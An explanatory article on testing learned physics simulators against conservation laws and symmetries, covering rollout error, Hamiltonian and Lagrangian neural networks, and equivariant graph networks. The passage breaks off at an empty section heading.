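# Checking learned physics simulators against conservation laws and symmetries

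## What are learned simulators checked against?

A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts how a physical system changes over time. It takes the state of the system at one moment, such as the positions and velocities of several thousand particles of water, and gives either the state a fraction of a second later or the rates of change, which ordinary code uses to compute that later state. Researchers have trained such networks on fluids, molecules, the atmosphere and walking robots, partly because conventional simulators can take years to build and a lot of computing to run. A learned simulator can work alone or as part of a world model, which is a model of how an environment responds over time that an AI system uses for prediction or planning.

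A learned simulator can be checked against a recording of what the real system did, or against conservation laws and symmetries. An isolated system's total energy and momentum stay constant, and its laws of motion are the same in every place and every direction. A prediction that breaks these rules is wrong, and an examiner can see that without knowing the correct prediction.

### One step and many steps

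In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) trained a network to simulate water, sand and a sticky material they called goop. For each particle, the network takes the particle's last five velocities, its material type and the offsets to nearby particles, and outputs an acceleration. A fixed rule then adds the acceleration to the velocity and the velocity to the position, which gives the next state. To predict further ahead, the program feeds each predicted state back in as the next input. The resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon.

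A simulator's error can be measured in two ways. One-step error is the error of a single prediction that starts from a true state. Rollout error is the distance between a whole rollout and what really happened. For a tank of water with 13,000 particles, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues report a mean squared error of 8.66 × 10⁻⁹ for one step and 10.1 × 10⁻³ over a rollout of 800 steps, which is about a million times larger. The tank is roughly one unit wide, so taking square roots shows that a typical particle is off by a ten-thousandth of the tank's width after one step and by a tenth of it over the rollout. Some of the rollout error comes from the chaotic motion of splashing water rather than from the network, since two almost identical starts drift apart in a real tank as well.

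The arithmetic of accumulation takes a few lines, and *Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) sets it out. Write δₙ for the distance between the predicted and the true state after n steps, and eₙ for the fresh error that the network makes at that point. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the true dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. Then

δₙ₊₁ ≤ eₙ + L δₙ.

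Each step multiplies the existing gap by at most L and adds a new error. If every new error has size ε and the rollout starts from an exact state, the gap after n steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this bound is just under 0.02 when L = 0.95, 0.1 when L = 1, and about 2.6 when L = 1.05.

*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) derives nearly the same inequality, except that L there is the network's stretching factor and the fresh errors are errors at true states. This separates new errors from the stretching of existing ones. A one-step test measures errors at true states directly, but it doesn't measure how the network stretches an existing difference.

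The error added at each step also grows during a rollout. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues point out that a network trained only on true states must take its own slightly wrong predictions as input in a rollout. Those inputs lie outside the training data, so the network makes larger errors, which push the next input further outside. To counter this, they added random noise to the velocities during training. More noise made one-step predictions worse, but rollouts were best with an intermediate amount.

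Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured the same conflict on a simulator of a four-legged robot. Singh trained some networks by teacher forcing, where every prediction starts from the true previous state, and others on their own eight-step rollouts. The teacher-forced networks' error was 0.90 times that of the others one step ahead, but twice as large at 100 steps, which is two seconds of walking, and five times as large at 368 steps. From step 29 on, they did worse than a forecast that nothing would change. Singh also started pairs of rollouts from almost identical internal states and measured how fast they separated. Networks trained one or two steps ahead amplified the difference, while those trained on eight or more of their own steps damped it. Amplification doesn't fully explain the errors in long rollouts, since the checkpoint released by the simulator's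 original developers also amplifies differences but is accurate. The work is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, on simulated data from one robot with one gait.

So a good one-step score is weak evidence about a rollout, and testing the rollout directly requires a recorded trajectory to compare it with. Often none exists, because people run simulators to get answers they do not already have. A conservation law can help in these cases because it constrains every step of the rollout and requires no recording.

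### A mass on a spring

The standard small example is a mass that slides without friction on the end of a spring. Its state is the set of numbers that determines its future motion. These are its position q, measured from the point where the spring is slack, and its momentum p, which is mass times velocity. Position alone is not enough because the mass passes through each point in both directions. The system's phase space is the plane with q along one axis and p along the other. Each point in the plane is one complete state, and the state traces a curve as the mass moves. A system with n position coordinates also has n momenta, so its phase space has 2n dimensions.

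With the mass and the stiffness of the spring both set to 1, the total energy is

H = p²/2 + q²/2,

where p²/2 is the energy of motion and q²/2 the energy in the spring. Energy written as a function of positions and momenta is called the Hamiltonian. It does more than label states, because the whole motion follows from it through Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For the spring these become dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. The velocity equals the momentum because the mass is 1, and the spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch. The energy then changes at the rate p·(dp/dt) + q·(dq/dt) = −pq + qp = 0. *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a survey of networks built on these equations, shows that the same cancellation occurs for any Hamiltonian that does not depend explicitly on time. In phase space, the spring's H is half the squared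 distance from the origin, so constant energy keeps the state on a circle, which it goes around once every 2π units of time.

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary network on noisy observations of this system. The network fitted the rates of change closely, but its rollouts drifted to higher or lower energies as small errors accumulated. The true trajectory is a circle, but the plotted rollout spirals inward, as if there were friction.

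A small error in a learned simulator can remove most of a system's energy over a long rollout. Suppose a network modelling a frictionless spring has learned dq/dt = p correctly but has dp/dt = −q − 0.01p instead of dp/dt = −q. On the circle of radius 1, its error never exceeds 0.01, one per cent of the spring's strongest pull, so it would score well on a one-step test. But the extra term changes the energy at the rate −0.01p², which is never positive, so the losses accumulate. After 100 units of time, about 16 oscillations, some 63 per cent of the energy has gone. Anyone who knows the energy function H can detect this by computing H along the rollout.

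Energy is a conserved quantity in this system. *Noether's razor*, a 2024 paper on learning such quantities from data, defines a conserved quantity as a function of the state that does not change along any trajectory. The definition covers every trajectory because a function can stay constant on one run by accident. Conserved quantities are not unique. If H stays constant, so do H² and H + 5. Many natural quantities are not conserved. For example, the momentum of the mass on the spring swings between positive and negative values.

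### Symmetries and Noether's theorem

A symmetry is a change to a system that leaves its laws of motion unchanged. A symmetry is continuous if the change can shrink smoothly to zero, like a shift by some distance or a rotation by some angle. Mirror reflection is a symmetry of many systems, but it is not continuous.

The link between symmetries and conserved quantities is usually stated using Lagrangians. A Lagrangian is a function of positions and velocities. In mechanics it is normally the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, so for the spring it is v²/2 − q²/2, where v is the velocity. The action is the integral of the Lagrangian over time along a path. A system follows a path for which small changes leave the action unchanged to first order. This condition gives the equations of motion, which for the spring are the same as before.

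In *Invariant Variation Problems* (1918), Emmy Noether proved that if a system's motion derives from a Lagrangian or a Hamiltonian, every continuous symmetry of that function yields a conserved quantity. Three pairs of symmetries and conserved quantities come up often.

- If the laws do not change with time, energy stays constant.
- If shifting the whole system in space changes nothing, its total momentum stays constant.
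- If rotating the whole system changes nothing, its total angular momentum stays constant.

In the Hamiltonian setting the proof is close to a single line. Any function O of the state changes along the motion at the rate

{O, H} = (∂O/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂O/∂p)(∂H/∂q).

Replacing H with O in Hamilton's equations gives a different motion, which is a shift in space when O is total momentum. Along this motion, H changes at the rate {H, O}, which is the negative of {O, H}, the rate at which O changes over time under H. If one rate is zero, so is the other, so total momentum is conserved if a shift in space doesn't change H.

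The spring in the example is attached to a wall, so moving the mass while the wall stays put changes H. The theorem's condition therefore fails, and momentum need not stay constant. If the spring instead joins two such masses to each other, with no wall, the potential energy is (q₁ − q₂)²/2. Shifting both masses by the same distance leaves this energy unchanged, so p₁ + p₂ stays constant, although each mass's momentum still oscillates.

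The theorem also does not apply to systems with friction, for a different reason. A spring with friction obeys the same law of motion at all times, yet it loses energy. This symmetry in time does not guarantee that energy is conserved, because the friction term does not come from the Hamiltonian H. A neural network's predictions need not come from a Hamiltonian either, so an equivariant network, whose output rotates with its input, can have a symmetry but lack the conserved quantity that a physicist would expect to go with it.

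### Three ways to bring physics in

The two masses on a free spring make a convenient test case, with total momentum as the law to respect.

The strictest method builds the conservation law into the architecture. The network computes a single number F from the states of two bodies, and the surrounding code adds F to the rate of change of one body's momentum and subtracts it from the other's. The total momentum then stays constant, up to rounding, whatever the network's weights are. Energy conservation can also be built in so that no choice of weights breaks it, but this takes a more elaborate construction, and the size of the time step matters too.

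Another method adds the law to the training objective. The network outputs two separate forces, F₁ and F₂, and the objective adds a penalty λ(F₁ + F₂)² to the ordinary prediction error. Much of the method's appeal is that it works with almost any network. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes such a constraint as "encouraged rather than guaranteed". The prediction error can outweigh the penalty, and λ is hard to choose when there are several penalties on different scales.

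The remaining option is to test the network after training, without changing the network or how it is trained. The examiner runs some rollouts and records p₁ + p₂ along each. This works for any network, including one whose weights are secret, but the result covers only those rollouts.

Of the three, only architecture makes a law hold for all weights and inputs. For example, Daw and colleagues built into the network of an older lake model the rule that water density must not decrease with depth, which is an ordering rule rather than a conservation law. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) recounts that the rule still held when they randomly switched off parts of the network, whereas rules imposed through penalties in the training objective do not survive such disturbances.

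*Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes related methods that take each state predicted by an unconstrained network and move it to one that satisfies the law. Because this correction is part of every prediction, these methods belong with the architectural approach.

As the Shanghai team notes, a hard constraint that encodes the wrong law biases the model in ways that a penalty would not. Singh tested two hard constraints on predictions of a robot's state. The state includes the direction of gravity as seen from the body, a vector whose length is 1 by definition. Rescaling the predicted vector to length 1 at each step cut the 368-step error by 3.5 per cent. Singh then forced the joint angles to follow the predicted joint speeds. That relation is only approximate at 50 steps a second, and enforcing it multiplied the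 error by 2.3.

When a conservation law is exact, building it into a simulator's architecture guarantees that the simulator obeys it. The two-mass network, for example, keeps its total momentum constant even with random weights, before any training. What can we conclude about a simulator if a conservation law is built into it, or if a test finds no violation of one?

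## How do Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks conserve energy?

Energy conservation is harder to build into a network than momentum conservation, because the formula for energy differs from system to system and the designer of a simulator often doesn't know it. Greydanus and colleagues avoided needing the formula by having the network output an energy function and using Hamilton's equations to compute the motion from it.

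### A network that outputs an energy

An ordinary network for the spring takes q and p and outputs estimates of dq/dt and dp/dt, with no constraint relating the two. A Hamiltonian neural network takes the same inputs but outputs a single number, the learned energy Ĥ(q, p). Each prediction takes three steps.

1. The network computes Ĥ at the current state.
2. Automatic differentiation, the routine that deep-learning software also uses in training, computes the slopes ∂Ĥ/∂q and ∂Ĥ/∂p with respect to the inputs.
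3. Ordinary code sets dq/dt = ∂Ĥ/∂p and dp/dt = −∂Ĥ/∂q, and a numerical solver turns these rates into a rollout.

Nobody has to supply energies for training. The data are states together with their measured rates of change, and the loss is

‖∂Ĥ/∂p − dq/dt‖ + ‖∂Ĥ/∂q + dp/dt‖.

The loss is zero when the derivatives of the learned Hamiltonian Ĥ reproduce the observed motion. Because the loss already contains derivatives of the network, each training update has to differentiate the network a second time.

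To see why Ĥ stays constant, write z for the whole state (q, p) and ∇Ĥ for the list of slopes. Hamilton's equations then read dz/dt = J∇Ĥ, where J is the matrix that swaps the two halves of a list and reverses one sign, turning (a, b) into (b, −a). Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, give the proof in one line:

dĤ/dt = ∇Ĥᵀ dz/dt = ∇Ĥᵀ J ∇Ĥ = 0.

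Ĥ stays constant through the same cancellation that keeps the true energy constant. With more coordinates, the terms cancel separately for each position and its momentum. This doesn't depend on the weights or the training data. If Ĥ is the height of a landscape over the phase plane, its gradient points straight uphill, J turns that direction through a right angle, and the state moves along a contour line. The contours of a network with random weights may not match those of the true energy, but the state still follows them. In practice, the solver takes finite steps, so Ĥ stays constant only up to the solver's error.

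### The 2019 experiments

Greydanus and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary network of the same size on five tasks. For the spring, they trained both on 25 trajectories of 30 noisy observations each, with energies between 0.2 and 1. They measured the test loss, which is the error in the predicted rates of change. They also measured the energy error, which is the mean squared difference between the true energy of a rollout and the energy it should have had.

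| System | Test loss, ordinary | Test loss, Hamiltonian | Energy error, ordinary | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.00038 |
| Simulated pendulum | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| Real pendulum | 0.0022 | 0.0060 | 0.39 | 0.014 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.000030 | 0.0000028 | 0.063 | 0.000039 |
| Pendulum seen as pixels | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.0093 | 0.00015 |

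On the spring, the two networks fit the rates of change equally well, but the ordinary network's squared energy error is about 450 times the Hamiltonian network's. The ordinary network's energy is typically wrong by 0.4, compared with 0.02 for the Hamiltonian network. The improvement is much smaller on the simulated pendulum, where the squared errors are 0.042 ± 0.010 for the ordinary network and 0.025 ± 0.005 for the Hamiltonian network. The typical error therefore falls only from 0.20 to 0.16, on energies between 1.3 and 2.3. The real pendulum had a little friction, which a network that cannot lose energy cannot represent, and the Hamiltonian network fitted its rates of change worse than the ordinary network did.

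A rollout can also conserve energy and still diverge from the true motion. In the two-body task, the ordinary network's orbits had completely diverged from the true ones after one revolution. The Hamiltonian network's orbits diverged more slowly, and their energy stayed stable. With three bodies, whose motion is chaotic, the Hamiltonian network's energy error was 0.042, against 110 for the ordinary network. Its test loss was no better (0.49 against 0.38, with uncertainties as large as the values), and Greydanus and colleagues write that both models struggled to predict the motion.

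### Learning a Lagrangian instead

Hamilton's equations hold only when p is the canonical momentum, which is the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to velocity. For a mass on a spring, this is mass times velocity. But sensors usually record velocities, and for other systems the conversion to canonical momentum can be complicated or unknown.

A Hamiltonian network that uses velocity in place of momentum cannot fit the motion of a particle pushed by a constant force to nearly the speed of light. Since dq/dt = v, the network needs ∂Ĥ/∂v = v, so Ĥ must be v²/2 plus some function of q. The predicted acceleration, −∂Ĥ/∂q, then depends only on position, but the real particle's acceleration shrinks as its speed rises.

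Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by training a network to output a Lagrangian L̂(q, v). The condition that the action doesn't change to first order gives the Euler-Lagrange equation,

d/dt (∂L̂/∂v) = ∂L̂/∂q.

The acceleration a is hidden in the time derivative on the left. Expanding that derivative with the chain rule gives (∂²L̂/∂v²) a + (∂²L̂/∂q∂v) v, and solving for a gives

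a = (∂²L̂/∂v²)⁻¹ [∂L̂/∂q − (∂²L̂/∂q∂v) v].

For the spring's true Lagrangian, v²/2 − q²/2, the second derivative in v is 1, the mixed derivative is 0 and the derivative in q is −q, so a = −q, which is the spring's correct acceleration. During training, the software computes the same derivatives of the network's L̂ and compares the resulting a with the observed acceleration. The canonical momentum ∂L̂/∂v appears in the calculation, but nobody has to measure it.

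With n coordinates, ∂²L̂/∂v² is an n × n matrix, which in ordinary mechanics holds the masses. The formula needs the inverse of this matrix, which doesn't exist if, for example, L̂ depends only linearly on one of the velocities. Cranmer and colleagues therefore use the pseudoinverse, a substitute that exists for every matrix. The computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of n. The second derivatives also restrict the choice of activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit of a network applies. The common ReLU function is a poor choice because it consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero.

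A Lagrangian network conserves the learned energy Ê = v ∂L̂/∂v − L̂. Along the motion, the time derivative of Ê is v [d/dt (∂L̂/∂v) − ∂L̂/∂q], and the Euler-Lagrange equation makes the bracket zero. Unlike the Hamiltonian proof, this one can fail if the matrix ∂²L̂/∂v² is singular, because the acceleration from the pseudoinverse may not satisfy the Euler-Lagrange equation, and then Ê can change.

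In their main test, Cranmer and colleagues trained a Lagrangian network and an ordinary neural network on accelerations of a double pendulum from 600,000 random starting states. The two reached almost the same loss. Over 100-step rollouts from 40 starting states, the error in the true energy averaged 0.4 per cent of the maximum potential energy for the Lagrangian network and 8 per cent for the ordinary one. In a test on a fast-moving particle, a Hamiltonian network failed when given velocities but succeeded when given canonical momenta. The Lagrangian network did equally well with velocities alone.

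### Giving the network more of the physics

Both designs leave the form of the energy open. Deep Lagrangian Networks, which Lutter, Ritter and Peters introduced in 2019 for controlling robots, fix most of it. They assume the Lagrangian of a system of rigid bodies,

L̂ = ½ vᵀM(q)v − V(q),

with a mass matrix M and a potential energy V that depend only on position. Zhong, Dey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Benchmarking Energy-Conserving Neural Networks for Learning Dynamics from Data*, explain how the networks keep M physically possible. One network outputs a triangular matrix C, and the code sets M = CCᵀ, which makes M symmetric and rules out negative kinetic energy. If M is also strictly positive definite, it has an inverse and the acceleration formula works. At the start of training, though, M tends to be close enough to singular to make training unstable, so programmers add a small positive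 constant to its diagonal. The assumed form suits robot arms. It excludes the fast particle, and also a charged particle in a magnetic field, as Cranmer and colleagues point out.

Finzi, Wang and Wilson (2020), in *Simplifying Hamiltonian and Lagrangian Neural Networks via Explicit Constraints*, simplify the energy by changing the coordinates. Physicists usually describe a chain of pendulums by the angles of its rods, because angles keep the rods' lengths fixed automatically. In angles, however, the mass matrix contains the cosine of the difference between every pair of angles, and its entries change as the chain moves. In Cartesian coordinates, with pᵢ the momentum of bob i, mᵢ its mass, yᵢ its height and g the strength of gravity, the energy is only

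H = Σ (|pᵢ|²/2mᵢ + mᵢ g yᵢ).

Learning this simple function in Cartesian coordinates does not by itself keep the rods rigid. Finzi and colleagues therefore supply the constraints, such as a constant distance between neighbouring bobs, and at each moment the code removes the part of the predicted motion that would violate them. The learned energy stays constant because rigid rods do no net work on the chain.

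Across Finzi and colleagues' test systems, the constrained networks were 10 to 100 times more accurate than Hamiltonian networks and Deep Lagrangian Networks. On a double pendulum, constrained networks trained on 20 trajectories beat a Hamiltonian network trained on 200 and an unconstrained network trained on 1,600. Much of this gain comes from prior knowledge, because the designers must specify which bodies are connected, though not how long the rods are. When the researchers removed a single constraint from a triple pendulum, the constrained network became slightly worse than an ordinary Hamiltonian one.

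Zhong and colleagues trained ten energy-conserving models on three pendulum systems and a gyroscope. The networks with explicit constraints made the most accurate predictions on every system. A fixed mass-matrix form helped on the double and quadruple pendulums but not on the gyroscope, and they did not determine why.

### Learned energy and true energy

All ten models in that comparison conserved their own learned energy, but in each, the true energy H of the predicted motion drifted from its correct value over the rollout. This is consistent with the proofs, which apply only to the learned energy, Ĥ or Ê.

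Suppose a network models a mass on a spring and has learned Ĥ = p²/2 + 0.55q², while the true energy is H = p²/2 + 0.5q². The learned spring is 10 per cent too stiff. If the mass starts at q = 1 with p = 0, Hamilton's equations for Ĥ give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −1.1q, and Ĥ stays at 0.55. The true energy is H = Ĥ − 0.05q², which is 0.50 at either end of the swing and 0.55 in the middle, so it rises and falls by a tenth of its starting value twice in every oscillation.

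The learned oscillation also has the wrong period, 5.99 units of time instead of 6.28. After about ten oscillations the two are half a cycle apart, so the predicted mass is at one end of its swing when the real mass is at the other.

A network can conserve the true energy and still get the timing wrong. If it learns Ĥ = 2H, both Ĥ and H stay exactly constant, but its rollouts run at twice the correct speed. If Ĥ has the same value in every state, its gradient is zero and nothing moves, so the network is useless even though it conserves energy, momentum and every other function of the state.

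Gruver and colleagues show why a network that fits the data closely can still have an Ĥ that is not close to H. Let E = Ĥ − H. Because Ĥ is constant during a rollout, any change in H equals the change in E with its sign reversed. The true energy therefore stays nearly constant only if E does too. Training compares the slopes of Ĥ and H, not their values, so a good fit makes the slope of E small, but a small slope can still add up to a large difference over a long distance. In the spring example, where the force is 10 per cent wrong at every amplitude, the true energy varies by 0.05 when the rollout starts from q = 1 and by 5 when it starts from q = 10.

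Still, the Hamiltonian form rules out energy errors that keep growing with time while the rollout stays in a bounded region. If the slope of E never exceeds δ within a region of width D, then E cannot vary by more than δD there, however long the rollout lasts. For an unconstrained network, Gruver and colleagues bound the energy error by Tδ times the largest slope of H, so the bound grows with the duration T. The spring with the spurious friction term −0.01p, for example, lost most of its energy over a long rollout. A Hamiltonian network with equally small errors, at most 0.01 wherever its rollout goes, could change the true energy by only about 0.02, or 4 per cent, on a swing of the same size, because its states are never much more than 2 units apart.

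δ is hard to know because it has to hold at every state the rollout reaches, while a low training loss shows only that the error is small on average at the states in the data. D also tends to grow with the number of coordinates.

### Where the better predictions come from

Gruver and colleagues tested whether energy conservation explains why Hamiltonian networks usually predict better than unconstrained ones on energy-conserving systems. To do this, they separated the properties that a Hamiltonian network combines. They compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, networks that directly output the rates of change that a solver uses to compute the trajectory. The test systems were simulated chains of pendulums, described by angles, and pendulums with spring links, described by Cartesian coordinates. All conserve energy exactly, and the test rollouts were 20 times as long as the training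 rollouts.

Gruver and colleagues plotted the error in the true energy against the overall rollout error for many trained Hamiltonian networks and neural ODEs. Both kinds of network fell along the same line. The Hamiltonian networks had smaller rollout errors, but at equal rollout error they conserved the true energy no better than the neural ODEs. In both, the energy error grew roughly in proportion to time.

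This result is compatible with the factor of 450 on the spring because the two comparisons matched networks on different errors. Greydanus and colleagues compared networks that predicted rates of change at single states equally well, whereas Gruver and colleagues compared networks with equally accurate rollouts. A rollout that loses energy ends up in the wrong states, so its rollout error is already high. Matching networks on rollout error therefore removes much of the difference in energy between them. The plot shows that once an examiner knows the rollout error, knowing that the architecture is Hamiltonian adds little information about the true energy. The plot cannot show by itself that conservation contributes nothing to accurate rollouts.

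A more direct test concerns symplecticity, the property that motion preserves area in phase space. Take a small patch of starting states for the spring and let each one move. Under Hamiltonian motion the patch may stretch and bend, but its area stays the same. With the friction term −0.01p, the area shrinks by about 1 per cent per unit of time as the states spiral inwards. With more coordinates, the condition applies to a sum of areas, one for each pair of position and momentum. On an ordinary phase space without holes, a vector of rates of change has this property exactly when it comes from some Hamiltonian. This let Gruver and colleagues impose Hamiltonian structure on a neural ODE without having it output an energy. If F is the predicted rate of change of the state and DF its matrix of derivatives, they added the penalty

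‖(J DF)ᵀ − J DF‖²

to the training loss. It is zero if and only if F is Hamiltonian. Even with the best weight on the penalty, the improvement in long rollouts was negligible, and networks that came very close to satisfying the condition did not predict consistently better.

What did help was second-order structure. In a mechanical system, position changes at a rate equal to the velocity, and forces act only on the velocity:

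dq/dt = v and dv/dt = A(q, v).

A plain neural ODE has to learn the first of these equations from data. Gruver and colleagues built it in, so the network had to learn only the acceleration A. This change alone brought neural ODEs close to the accuracy of Hamiltonian networks on many of the systems, although the learned dynamics need not conserve anything. The Hamiltonian networks in common use after 2019 already have this structure, because they split Ĥ into a kinetic part pᵀM⁻¹p/2 and a potential part V(q). Hamiltonian networks without the split were less accurate.

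Second-order structure doesn't explain every result. On the pendulum chains, Hamiltonian networks kept an advantage, which Gruver and colleagues attribute to the angular coordinates. In angles, the formula for Ĥ is much shorter than the formulas for the accelerations derived from it, so Ĥ is easier to learn. The advantage disappeared on the spring pendulums, where the two are about equally complicated. The plain neural ODE beat both more structured networks on two other systems, a magnetic pendulum and a freely rotating rigid body, perhaps because Hamiltonian networks are hard to train on complicated systems.

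Second-order structure also doesn't explain the original result on the spring. The 2019 network learned Ĥ as a single function, without splitting it into kinetic and potential energy, so neither it nor its competitor had second-order structure built in. The two networks differed only in whether the rates of change were derived from a scalar, yet their energy errors differed by a factor of 450. The most likely interpretation of the two papers together is that the Hamiltonian form prevents the slow gain or loss of energy seen on simple systems, but that most of its advantage in prediction on harder systems comes from having simpler functions to learn.

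### Larger systems

Friedl, Jaquier and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale* that applications of Hamiltonian networks remain limited to systems of two to five dimensions. They had difficulty training one directly on a simulated pendulum system with 15 degrees of freedom (position coordinates), and it gave no stable long-term predictions.

Their alternative is to learn the motion in a compressed space, using an autoencoder. Its first network, the encoder, compresses the 15 positions and 15 momenta to three of each. A Hamiltonian network predicts the motion of the compressed state, and the autoencoder's second network, the decoder, reconstructs the full state. The decoder is symplectic by construction, so the decoded motion keeps a Hamiltonian structure. On the pendulum system, the average error in position after 0.25 seconds was 17 per cent of the true value,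 against 53 per cent for the network trained directly. The error of the compressed method rose to 71 per cent after five seconds. A Hamiltonian network trained on the true three-coordinate description, which would not be available in practice, still had an error of 54 per cent, so most of the long-term error did not come from the compression.

Friedl and colleagues designed this pendulum system to be almost reducible to three coordinates, which favours their method. They also applied it to 90 interacting vortices and to a simulated cloth with 600 degrees of freedom. On the vortices, a compressed space with six dimensions did slightly better than one with ten. They interpret this as a trade-off between describing the system in enough detail and keeping it small enough for a Hamiltonian network, so the limit on size still applies inside the compressed space. The cloth loses energy through damping,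 so it doesn't test energy conservation. *A Riemannian Framework for Learning Reduced-Order Lagrangian Dynamics* (Friedl, Jaquier and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier version of the approach, which uses a Lagrangian network in the compressed space, and covers a pendulum, a rope and a cloth.

With compression, the guarantee applies less directly to the real system, because the model keeps the learned energy of the compressed state constant. The true energy of the decoded state stays constant only if this learned energy matches the true energy of the states that the decoder produces. The learned energy also excludes the energy of any motion that the compression leaves out.

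A model can also handle large systems by assembling the energy from small parts. *Learning the Dynamics of Particle-based Systems with Lagrangian Graph Neural Networks* (Bhattoo, Ranu and Krishnan, 2022) treats a system as a graph, with particles as nodes and springs or rods as links. Small networks, shared across the graph, compute a kinetic energy for each particle and potential energies for the particles and links, and the code combines these into one Lagrangian. The number of weights doesn't depend on the number of particles, so the trained model can run on systems of other sizes. Bhattoo and colleagues report simulating systems a hundred times larger than those in training. Friedl and colleagues object in their 2026 paper that such models assume all particles move and interact in similar ways, which suits a uniform material better than a robot.

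Bhattoo and colleagues also prove that their model conserves total momentum exactly when there is no external field. The model's links depend only on the distances between particles, so the learned Lagrangian has the symmetry that Noether's theorem requires for momentum conservation.

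## What do equivariant graph networks guarantee?

Most graph simulators output accelerations or new positions directly. Unlike the simulator of Bhattoo and colleagues, they have no Lagrangian whose symmetry would conserve momentum. Often the only physics in their architecture is equivariance, meaning that the output rotates, shifts or reflects along with the input.

### Passing messages between particles

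In these simulators, the nodes of the graph are particles, and an edge joins two particles if they are close enough to affect each other. Each node i has a list of numbers hᵢ, called its features, which initially represent facts such as the particle's material. In each round of message passing, a small network computes a message for every edge, using the features of the two nodes it joins. A second small network then computes each node's new features from its old features and the sum of the messages arriving at it. After K rounds, a particle's features can depend on particles up to K edges away. A final network, the decoder, converts the features into accelerations.

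Because all nodes and edges share the same small networks, renumbering the particles only renumbers the output. The simulator of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues works this way. It also uses the offsets between particles instead of their absolute positions, so it makes the same prediction wherever the scene is. But it feeds the components of each offset into an ordinary network, which need not treat all directions alike. *Learning Physical Dynamics with Subequivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that after training on dominoes that fall from left to right, this simulator predicts such falls well but does badly when the row is turned to face another way.

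Garcia Satorras, Hoogeboom and Welling (2021), in *E(n) Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, designed a layer that cannot depend on direction in this way. With xᵢ for the position of particle i, the layer computes

mᵢⱼ = φₑ(hᵢ, hⱼ, |xᵢ − xⱼ|²)

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + C Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ) φₓ(mᵢⱼ)

hᵢ′ = φₕ(hᵢ, Σⱼ mᵢⱼ).

The sums run over all particles j other than i, and C is 1/(M − 1) for M particles. The three φ's are small neural networks, and φₑ can also take fixed facts about the edge as input. φₓ outputs a single number, the weight of the message. A positive weight moves particle i directly away from particle j, and a negative weight moves it towards j.

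To prove equivariance, replace every position x by Qx + t, where Q is a rotation or reflection and t is a shift. The shift cancels in each difference and Q does not change lengths, so

|(Qxᵢ + t) − (Qxⱼ + t)|² = |Q(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² = |xᵢ − xⱼ|².

Every message therefore keeps its value, and so do the weights and the new features. The new position becomes

Qxᵢ + t + C Σⱼ Q(xᵢ − xⱼ) φₓ(mᵢⱼ) = Qxᵢ′ + t,

which is the old output, rotated and shifted. The output of one layer is a valid input for the next, so the property extends to any stack of layers and to whole rollouts, whatever the weights of the small networks.

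For moving particles, Garcia Satorras and colleagues add a velocity. The layer first computes vᵢ′ = φᵥ(hᵢ) vᵢ + C Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ) φₓ(mᵢⱼ), where vᵢ is the initial velocity and φᵥ outputs a single number, and then sets xᵢ′ = xᵢ + vᵢ′. Rotating the system rotates the velocities and shifting it leaves them unchanged, so the same proof works. Other designs, such as tensor field networks, also give each node higher-order tensors, which are arrays of numbers that describe directional patterns and follow fixed rules under rotation. These designs can represent more directional information but require more computation.

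When a scene is rotated or shifted, an equivariant network's prediction rotates or shifts with it, so the network is as accurate on every copy as on the original and makes the same mistakes.

### Symmetric but not conserving

Drag is a simple example of a rotation-equivariant law that doesn't conserve energy. Suppose a particle with velocity v has acceleration −γv, where γ is a positive constant. Applying a rotation Q to the velocity rotates the acceleration in the same way, since −γQv = Q(−γv), and the law doesn't depend on position. But kinetic energy falls at a rate of 2γ times its current value. The layer with velocities can represent such a law. If φₓ always outputs 0 and φᵥ always outputs 0.9, each application of the layer removes 10 per cent of the momentum and 19 per cent of the kinetic energy.

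The layer can also break momentum conservation without any drag. For example, two equal masses might start at rest on a line, at positions 0 and 1, with no outside force acting on them. For two particles, C = 1. If φₓ gives a weight of 0.3 to the message that moves the first mass and 0.1 to the one that moves the second, the first mass moves to 0 + (0 − 1) × 0.3 = −0.3 and the second to 1 + (1 − 0) × 0.1 = 1.1. Their centre of mass moves from 0.5 to 0.4. If the weights stay the same, applying the layer again moves it to 0.26, so the pair keeps moving along the line without an outside force.

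The weights can differ because φₑ takes hᵢ and hⱼ in order, and swapping them can change the message. The two masses must have different features, such as different electric charges, because identical features would give equal weights and the centre of mass wouldn't move. The update is still fully equivariant. If the masses start at 5 and 6, they end at 4.7 and 6.1, which is the same motion shifted by 5. Noether's theorem doesn't rule out the centre of mass moving, because the update doesn't come from a Lagrangian or a Hamiltonian.

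### Opposite forces and potentials

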